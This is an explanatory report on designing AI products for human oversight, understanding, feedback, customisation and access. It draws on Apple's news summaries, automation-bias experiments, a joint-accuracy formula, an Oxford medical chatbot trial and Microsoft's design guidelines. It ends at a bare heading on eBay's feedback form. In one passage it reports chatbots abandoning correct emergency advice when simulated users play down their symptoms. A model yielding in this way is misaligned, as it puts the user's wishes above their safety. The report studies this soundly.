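# How AI products build in human oversight, understanding, feedback, customisation and access

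## What an AI product adds to a model's output

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction, a recommendation, a piece of text or a proposed action. Developers train it by using large amounts of data to adjust the program until its outputs are good enough to use. Most people use a model only through a product that a company has built around it, such as a chat window, a phone feature or a diagnostic tool in a clinic. The company's designers decide what the user can tell the model, how the output appears, and what the user can do when the output is wrong. These decisions define the interaction process, meaning the steps by which people give information to an AI product and understand, check, correct or adjust what it does.

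Developers often test a model alone, but the public uses it together with the process built around it. If a model is right nine times in ten on a test, its users may be right more often or less often than that.

Apple's notification summaries, for example, use a language model to condense a pile of iPhone alerts into a line or two. That line is the output, and the interaction process is everything around it, including the label and typeface, the tap that opens the original alerts, and the switch that turns summaries off. In December 2024, some readers saw a summary falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. It appeared next to the BBC's logo, as though the BBC had written it. The BBC complained that month and heard nothing until January, according to its article *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.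 Apple then promised an update to make the AI's role clearer and, after more criticism, switched summaries off for all news and entertainment apps.

The model had written a false sentence, and the product had shown it under a news organisation's name without making clear that a machine wrote it. In July 2025, MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* reported that the summaries had returned in a test version of iOS 26. The changes users could see were all to the process. 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* describes news summaries labelled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" and a one-time prompt to turn them off or continue. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* adds that the setup screen warned in red that summarising can change a headline's meaning,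 and that users could report a concern.

Apple had also been improving the models, but they still make errors that somebody needs to catch. For *On-Device Foundational Biases*, AI Forensics gave Apple's model 900 ambiguous social scenarios, and in 15% of them the summary contained an association that the original text did not. AI Forensics chose ambiguous texts on purpose, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary messages.

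### Oversight, understanding, customisation and access

People need four things from the interaction process, and the lack of each one causes a different problem for users.

Human oversight means that a person monitors the AI system and has the knowledge and power to correct, override or stop it. Without oversight, a wrong output takes effect unchecked. For the news summaries, the only overseer was the reader, who had to open the alert to find the mistake. An editor at the BBC would have spotted it at a glance but had no way to correct it.

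Understanding means that users can tell what an output is, where it came from and how far to trust it. A reader who mistakes a machine's paraphrase for a journalist's headline has no reason to check it. Feedback goes from users to the provider, which may otherwise keep repeating an error that thousands of people have noticed. Gmail's spam filter is a simple example. It gets better at identifying similar emails as a user reports more spam, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*.

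Customisation covers the settings, instructions and stored memories that let a user change how the product behaves. For example, Apple lets Mac users turn summaries on or off for all apps or for individual ones, so someone can have a busy group chat summarised but not the news.

Access means that people can use the product whatever their abilities. In iOS 18.1, a related Apple feature summarised an email at the press of a button. The summary appeared on the screen, but testers reported in AppleVis' *Apple Intelligence Text Summaries are not Fully Accessible to VoiceOver Users* that VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader for blind users, spoke only "Loading". VoiceOver could read the same feature's lists and tables, which suggests that the fault lay in how the screen presented the text. Until Apple fixed it in iOS 18.2, the model produced summaries that blind users could not access through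 VoiceOver.

### Too much reliance and too little

People over-rely on a model when they accept a wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Trust alone is therefore a poor target for a designer, because a user who accepts every output never under-relies but also catches no errors.

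One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated, so these results do not carry over directly to a working clinic, but they show that expertise reduces the bias without removing it.

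### Joint accuracy

How much do these mistakes cost? Joint accuracy is how often the person and the model together reach the right answer, and it depends on three numbers. Let m be how often the model is right, a how often the person ends up right when the model is right, and r how often the person ends up right when the model is wrong. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so

joint accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × r

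A model with an accuracy of 0.90 (m = 0.90) might be paired with a person who keeps 95% of its right answers (a = 0.95) and corrects 20% of its wrong ones (r = 0.20). In 1,000 cases, the model gets 900 right, of which the person keeps 855 and spoils 45. The person also corrects 20 of the model's 100 wrong answers. Together they get 875 right, a joint accuracy of 0.875, which is worse than the model alone. If the person corrected 60% of the wrong answers (r = 0.60), joint accuracy would rise to 0.915. The break-even point is r = 0.45, where the person corrects as many answers as they spoil.

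Adding a person helps, then, only if the person can catch the model's errors without rejecting too many right answers. And "too many" shrinks as models improve. With m = 0.99, a person who still rejects one right answer in twenty spoils about 50 answers in 1,000, and there are only 10 errors to catch, so even perfect vigilance leaves the pair behind the model. (Joint accuracy counts every mistake equally. Where one missed error could kill somebody, a few dozen needless rejections may be a fair price.)

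*Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains a and r with a model in which people form their own answer before they see the AI's. When the advice is right, they end up right if they already were or if they switch. When the advice is wrong, they end up right only if they already were and don't switch. In this model, r can never exceed the person's unaided accuracy. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone, and switches to bad advice in half of those cases, has an r of 0.30.

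Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, measured all the quantities in the formula. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums and asked whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They then showed the same pictures with probability scores that participants believed came from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up the scores to favour the right diagnosis on 18 pictures and a wrong one on 3, so m was 0.86. With the scores in view, participants were right on 83% of the pictures where the advice was right and on 25% where it was wrong. The formula gives 0.86 × 0.83 + 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.75, which matches the 75% the researchers recorded.

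The same doctors had scored 64% without the AI's advice, so the advice helped them, but they still did worse than the AI alone. The advice misled them on the three pictures the AI got wrong, where their accuracy had been 41% before they saw it. Most of the shortfall, though, came from under-reliance. The doctors rejected so much correct advice that catching all three of the AI's errors would only have brought them about level with it.

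An assistant can also make people more accurate on questions the model gets right and less accurate on questions it gets wrong, and the average then hides the damage. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers of AI face, such as whether an AI's plan is safe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 78.0%. The researchers then gave raters three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. The committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, going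 from 62.5% to 61.7%. The researchers do not present this as proof that the assistance caused the change, though a second method of assistance, with a different model, came with a similar drop.

The wider literature shows a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. An Oxford trial of medical advice from chatbots is a stark example of that shortfall. The 0.35 figure is based on far fewer results, 171 compared with 1,955, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits. Still, the same team found the same pattern in 2024, when they did the work by hand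 and covered mostly older kinds of AI. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, though that is a correlation across very different studies.

### What an overseer needs

To raise r, a product team has to ask what stops people from catching errors. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

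The overseer must have the power to intervene, called causal power. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button does not work, or if everyone in the workplace ignores their objections by default. Without it, even an overseer who spots every error cannot improve joint accuracy.

Overseers have epistemic access when they know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. An overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning may lack this knowledge. A judge may also lack it after seeing a high risk score for a defendant and then noticing mainly the evidence that fits the score. One remedy Sterz and colleagues discuss is to show people the machine's answer only after they have made up their own minds.

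Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying focused on the task. A person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, for example, may fail at this because the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Reliable systems make the problem worse, since it is rational to stop watching something that rarely fails.

The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could override high rankings for applicants of colour, making the outcome worse despite having power, knowledge and self-control. An overseer can also do harm from more ordinary motives, such as letting a doubtful output pass because overriding it means filing a report.

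This is a conceptual argument, and nobody has shown by experiment that the four conditions are enough. Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different degrees of each. The argument is most useful for finding the weak point in a particular design, including designs subject to a legal duty of oversight such as the EU's.

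The conditions for human oversight can also weaken with use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask the user's permission along the way. Users who answer many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long reliance on automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports.

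In a small study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, which left under 15 seconds for each if they checked them all. Many tried to, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that used their judgement, such as learning where the grader was weak and looking for points it had wrongly awarded, or making sure that borderline students got a fair mark.

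## Medical advice from a chatbot: the model alone and the model with a user

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are usually the only ones checking its advice, and few of them know enough medicine to catch a mistake. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research group KFF in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

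In an Oxford trial of medical advice from chatbots, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine falling ill at home and decide what to do (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The scenarios described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history. They included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

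Participants then chose the health service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. An answer counted as right only if it matched the option the three doctors had unanimously chosen. The researchers also asked participants to name every medical condition they thought relevant. Four more doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario, and the researchers merged their lists. Participants got credit for naming any one condition on the merged list and lost nothing for wrong guesses.

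The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Most participants did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full text of each scenario and asking the same two questions.

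### Where the right answers got lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

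Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. When people described the same scenario in their own words, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of users named one in their answer. So about a quarter of the cases went wrong before the model suggested a relevant condition, and at least another third went wrong afterwards.

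The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. It does not penalise wrong guesses, so a longer list is more likely to contain a right answer. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have an advantage.

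The choice of health service doesn't have this problem, because everyone picks one of five options. The gap is smaller there. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, and users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users was too small to rule out chance. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

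Even on their own, the models were not very good at judging how soon a patient needs help. A review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found average scores of 58% to 70% for language models on similar questions and 47% to 62% for lay people. Those studies used different cases and scales, but they suggest that a model can identify what is wrong with a patient far more reliably than it can judge how soon the patient needs help.

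In the eardrum experiment, every doctor saw the same advice, so the model's accuracy (m in the formula for joint accuracy) was fixed. A chatbot's accuracy depends on what the user types, so the user can lower m before there is any advice to accept or reject.

### What happened in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about the pain but not its location, severity or frequency, which would have pointed to gallstones.

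Two people with the brain bleed scenario wrote nearly the same message to GPT-4o, describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. (A stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the second user's message should arguably have been enough.)

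Users can hardly be blamed for this, because someone without medical training has no reason to think that how quickly a headache comes on matters more than how severe it is. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that learning what to ask is an important part of a doctor's training, as it is for lawyers and plumbers.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing symptoms. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were barely relevant to the case. In another, the model gave the user part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

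Even when the right condition came up, users had trouble recognising it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Two users seemed to judge the advice by its manner, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

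Some users corrected the model. In one case, Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, but the user redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

These participants were each paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. The trial can't show whether someone in real pain would describe it more fully or be too frightened or tired to write much.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

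Developers commonly test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues used 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of these, that covered the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, which is roughly the pass mark for a human. But a model's score on a condition was largely unrelated to how well people using that model did on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

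This is perhaps unsurprising, because an exam question includes all the relevant facts. The researchers also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, which seems like a better test than an exam because the model has to hold a conversation. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants on both measures.

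The simulated patients' error varied between scenarios, so a developer could not get the right figure by subtracting a constant amount. If they scored 10 points higher in one scenario than in another on the choice of service, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. On naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. A company relying on them would not learn which illnesses its users were likely to get wrong.

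Simulated users also differ from real ones outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks in which a user works with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on the hardest ones.

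These results make some impressive figures hard to interpret. The system in *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) guides patients through flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It followed them correctly in 99.1% of 37,200 tests, all of which used simulated conversations. The tests show that the software can follow a flowchart, but they don't show whether a worried person would give it the right answers.

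### Are the results out of date?

The participants held their conversations between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three that they used. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do any better. One of the researchers takes a firmer position in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, writing that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

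Evidence from newer models supports part of that reply. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as consumers use them. They wrote four short scripts in which a patient opens with a vague complaint and reveals the danger later. One begins, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." The patient later reveals insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped dose and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

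All three models replied to that first message with advice on looking after yourself at home, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medication. In 9 of the 12 conversations across all four scripts, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. They also asked questions, often in the same message, but a sick person might stop reading before reaching them. The models handled the opening "chest hurt" much better, presumably because it sounds alarming.

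The researchers then added an instruction to ask the most important questions first. The number of conversations in which the models gave home-care advice before the user had answered any questions fell from 9 in 12 to none. A developer could add such an instruction in an afternoon. But even with it, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, so a model could ask questions earlier and still miss important ones. The test was small, with one run per script, and involved no real patients.

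Users can also talk a model out of a correct answer. In *SIM-UT* (2026), chatbots running on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma initially recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but tended to back down when a simulated user played the symptom down, for instance calling the bleeding "literally just a tiny amount". Tests with simulated users are enough to show that this can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. In a separate test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), cited by Hua and colleagues, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends had minimised the symptoms.

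None of these tests had a lay person make a decision, so they can't show whether a newer model would change the Oxford trial's overall result. They do show that incomplete or misleading descriptions still cause problems.

A different product can help people decide where to seek care, even without a newer model. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people in Germany whether a set of symptoms called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. The researchers then entered the symptoms into either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, showed participants the result and asked them again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% to 54.2%).

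Most of Ada's benefit came from mild cases. The share of self-care cases that participants recognised rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT. In separate interviews, people liked that Ada estimated how common each possible condition was and complained that ChatGPT didn't. That may explain some of the difference, though Ada may also have given better advice on these cases. Participants never described the symptoms themselves, so the experiment didn't test the step where many of the Oxford conversations went wrong.

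### Chatbots that ask the questions

If users don't know what to mention, a chatbot could interview them as a doctor would. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Wayfinding AI, a chatbot Google researchers built to do this. In a randomised, blinded comparison, people rated it more helpful and more relevant to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. Participants in the wider research valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

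However, ratings are weak evidence of better decisions. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming the conditions.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot interview with real patients. The system, AMIE, runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and chooses each question based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks. Before giving an assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it. One hundred patients at a Boston clinic used it up to five days before an appointment. When the researchers checked the medical records eight weeks later, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and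 among its top three in 75%.

That is encouraging because these people were describing their own illnesses. But the study had no control group, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. A doctor watched every conversation and corrected errors with the patient afterwards. Another doctor then saw the patient, so patients never had to decide alone what was wrong or where to go.

A larger trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients in China to see a specialist with or without first using PreA, a chatbot that takes a medical history. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used PreA on their own (3.14 minutes instead of 4.41), and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Sorin and Klang (2026) note in their review of this research, *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, that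 specialists in the comparison group received a report containing only the patient's age and sex. They add that shorter visits and fuller records do not show that doctors understood the patient's main problem more accurately.

Both systems prepare a patient to see a doctor, which is easier than replacing the visit. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with the US provider Included Health that will compare Google's AI with standard clinical practice for real patients.

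### Microsoft's simulated consultations

The most striking recent scores come from a study without real patients. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

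Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, but that neither took part in the comparison. He also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. So models have improved a great deal since the Oxford trial, including at deciding what to ask.

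The study leaves out both steps at which the Oxford participants lost correct answers. The simulated patient's answers come from a written case, not from someone who may not realise that a symptom matters. The system also gives the final diagnosis itself, so nobody has to pick it out from several suggestions. The 83% therefore corresponds to the 94.9% that the Oxford models scored alone, on much easier cases, not to their users' result. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

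## Microsoft's design guidelines and eBay's feedback form

The public was already using medical chatbots when Bean and colleagues identified the mistakes people make with them. Designers would rather find such problems before release, so they write rules for how a product should behave towards its users and check a draft against those rules. Some of the best-known rules go back to an email assistant that Microsoft built in the 1990s.

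### When to act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz set out 12 principles for software in which either the user or the program can start a task. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its wording how likely the user was to want a calendar appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details itself. LookOut had learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

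Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Each option has one utility for the case where the user wants it and another for the case where they don't, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Then

expected utility = p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if not wanted)

Horvitz gives no values for these utilities, but a designer might choose the following:

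| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Acting on a wrong guess scores 0 because a calendar suddenly covers the email. Asking the user a question is slightly annoying whatever they answer. Doing nothing when the user wanted help scores 0.2 because they can still make the appointment by hand.

Suppose LookOut estimates the probability at 0.5. Acting has an expected utility of 0.5, doing nothing has 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, and asking has 0.8, so LookOut should ask. With these utilities, it should do nothing when the probability is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

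The thresholds move with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the assistant should be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come. If that lowered the 0.2 in the table to 0, LookOut should start asking at 0.20 instead of 0.25. Users could also set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. (Whoever sets the alert threshold for a clinic's software has to make the same trade-off.)

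Horvitz also tried to limit the trouble wrong guesses caused users. If LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. If the user ignored its question, it apologised and disappeared. It also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users spent more time reading them.

The rule depends on accurate inputs. If LookOut estimated a probability of 0.9 when the true figure was 0.6, it would act when it should have asked. Horvitz's paper reports how long people read before scheduling, but includes no test of whether LookOut helped them schedule meetings faster or more accurately.

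### Eighteen guidelines from 168 recommendations

Over the next 20 years, researchers and companies published a lot of similar advice in scattered places. Designers needed it because AI products break some of the rules for ordinary software. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) contrasts a web form, which can show a user exactly what is wrong with an email address, with a face recognition system, which may give no sign that it has picked the wrong person.

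Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at Microsoft, collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and academic papers for *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. Three team members sorted the recommendations into 35 concepts. They then removed concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too narrow or not specific to AI, which left 20.

Eleven team members next spent an hour each looking for examples in AI products of their choice, 13 in all. The team then merged overlapping guidelines and dropped some that they couldn't observe in an interface. They removed "Fallback to a human where appropriate" because they had found few examples of it and judged it to be part of a broader guideline about doing less when the system is unsure. That made the list tidier, but a designer using it could easily forget to provide a human fallback.

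The team aimed to start each guideline with a verb, keep it to about ten words at most and avoid conjunctions such as "and", so that a designer could say whether a product follows it. The final 18 guidelines cover four stages of use:

| Stage | What the product should do |
|---|---|
| At first | Make clear what it can do and how often it may be wrong |
| During use | Act or interrupt at a suitable time; show information relevant to the task; match social norms; avoid reinforcing unfair stereotypes |
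| When it is wrong | Be easy to call up, easy to dismiss and easy to correct; do less, or ask, when unsure of the user's goal; explain why it did what it did |
| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from the user's behaviour; change cautiously; encourage feedback on particular outputs; show what effect a user's action will have; provide overall settings; announce changes |

To test the list, the team adapted heuristic evaluation, a method in which specialists check a product against a set of design principles. They recruited 49 people with experience in interaction design or research and assigned each a feature of a popular product, such as route planning in a navigation app. The test covered 20 products, two from each of ten categories. Participants looked for places where their product followed or broke each guideline.

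After the team had removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained. The product followed the guideline in 313, broke it in 277 and fell in between in 89. In the other 106, the participant thought the guideline didn't apply. Specialists could find plenty of faults in successful products, but these counts aren't rates of compliance, because participants chose their own examples.

Products often remembered recent interactions and showed relevant information. They did worse at showing how well they worked, explaining what they had done and providing overall settings, all of which an overseer would want. One navigation app labelled its suggested route the "best" without giving the criteria.

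Participants also disagreed about what counted as a fault. One thought a navigation app's information couldn't be biased. Another noticed that users couldn't set their own walking speed, so the app assumed everyone was healthy. Amershi and colleagues suggest more diverse evaluators would catch more of these problems.

Some participants confused one guideline with another, so the team rewrote nine guidelines. Eleven other experts mostly preferred the new wording, but five still found it hard to tell "what the system can do" from "how well the system can do what it can do".

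### Turning guidelines into requirements

"Support efficient correction" is clearer than "build trust", but it is still too vague for a tester to judge whether a product meets it. A team building a new version of LookOut would need to write something more specific.

The requirement for efficient dismissal could be that one click or key press closes a suggestion, leaves the email open and stops the suggestion from returning for that message. A tester could check this in a minute.

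For efficient correction, users should be able to change the date of a proposed appointment without re-entering the time, title or guests. The team could show 20 people an appointment on the wrong day and count how many fix it before saving. The test would also show how many people never noticed the mistake and so wouldn't be helped by an edit button.

The requirement to make clear how often the system may be wrong is harder to check because it concerns what users believe. Before first use, the product could state how often it gets the date wrong. The team could then ask new users how many appointments in 100 they expect to be wrong and compare their answers with the measured error rate.

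Amershi and colleagues left Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty out of their guidelines because developers apply it inside the model, where an inspector looking at the screen can't see it. For example, an inspector can see that LookOut asked a question, but not whether 0.25 was a sensible threshold for asking.

### Do users prefer products that follow the guidelines?

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran a separate online experiment on each guideline. Participants read descriptions of two fictional office products, Kelso and Ione, which were the same except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. They rated both products and said which they would rather use.

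In the 16 experiments that worked, 87% of the 1,043 participants preferred the product that followed the guideline. The figure ranged from 98% for explaining what the system did to 61% for showing relevant information. In that last case, a document editor defined acronyms as the user's workplace used them, while its rival always gave a standard list. Some people preferred the standard list because they wanted to see every definition, and others worried about mistakes or about the software reading their files. (Each experiment used a different product or feature, so these figures don't show which guidelines matter most.)

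In the experiment on social norms, 26% of participants preferred the ruder product, which told users "You made a mistake". Worryingly, some of them preferred it because its bluntness sounded confident. The result for explanations also gives some cause for concern, because participants rated the product as more trustworthy after reading only that an explanation was available, without seeing the explanation.

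Two experiments failed because the descriptions didn't bring out the intended difference. One was about making clear how well the system works. In the earlier study by Amershi and colleagues, a practitioner had praised a music app for the phrase "we think you'll like", which hinted that the app could be wrong. Most users may miss such a hint, though. Li and colleagues compared a similar hedge, "designs you might like", with "designs you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 couldn't tell the descriptions apart, and 20 noticed the different wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked.

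The 87% measures people's opinions of a product they read about but didn't use. They had no wrong outputs to catch, so the experiments can't show whether following the guidelines improves joint accuracy.

### Google's guidebook and advice for generative AI

Google publishes a longer handbook, the People + AI Guidebook. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, found that practitioners use it to solve design problems, and also to teach, communicate with colleagues in other roles and develop their companies' own resources. The practitioners wanted more help generating ideas and defining the problem at the start of a project, to avoid building a product that fails.

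Microsoft's 18 guidelines are of limited use when a team is choosing which problem to solve, because Microsoft chose rules that people can check by looking at an interface. A team that has picked the wrong problem could follow all of them. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* website now offers a workbook to help teams decide which guidelines to apply and how, so they can at least discuss them during planning.

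Generative AI also changes what users have to do, because they must describe the result they want to a chatbot, rather than just enter a destination as they would in a route planner. Much can go wrong before there is any output to correct. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Berkeley Lab in California, reports that people she interviewed were tired of rewriting their requests, and one said it might be easier to do the work themselves.

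Cohoon recommends that products help people write their requests, for example by asking follow-up questions. This might have helped the Oxford participant who never told the chatbot where the pain was. She also suggests a stop button, a view of proposed code changes before the user accepts them, and quotes and links alongside a research summary so the reader can check it. Several of these suggestions apply usability principles that Rolf Molich and Jakob Nielsen published in 1990. Her article is a short piece of advice, and she doesn't test whether the features work.

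### eBay's feedback form

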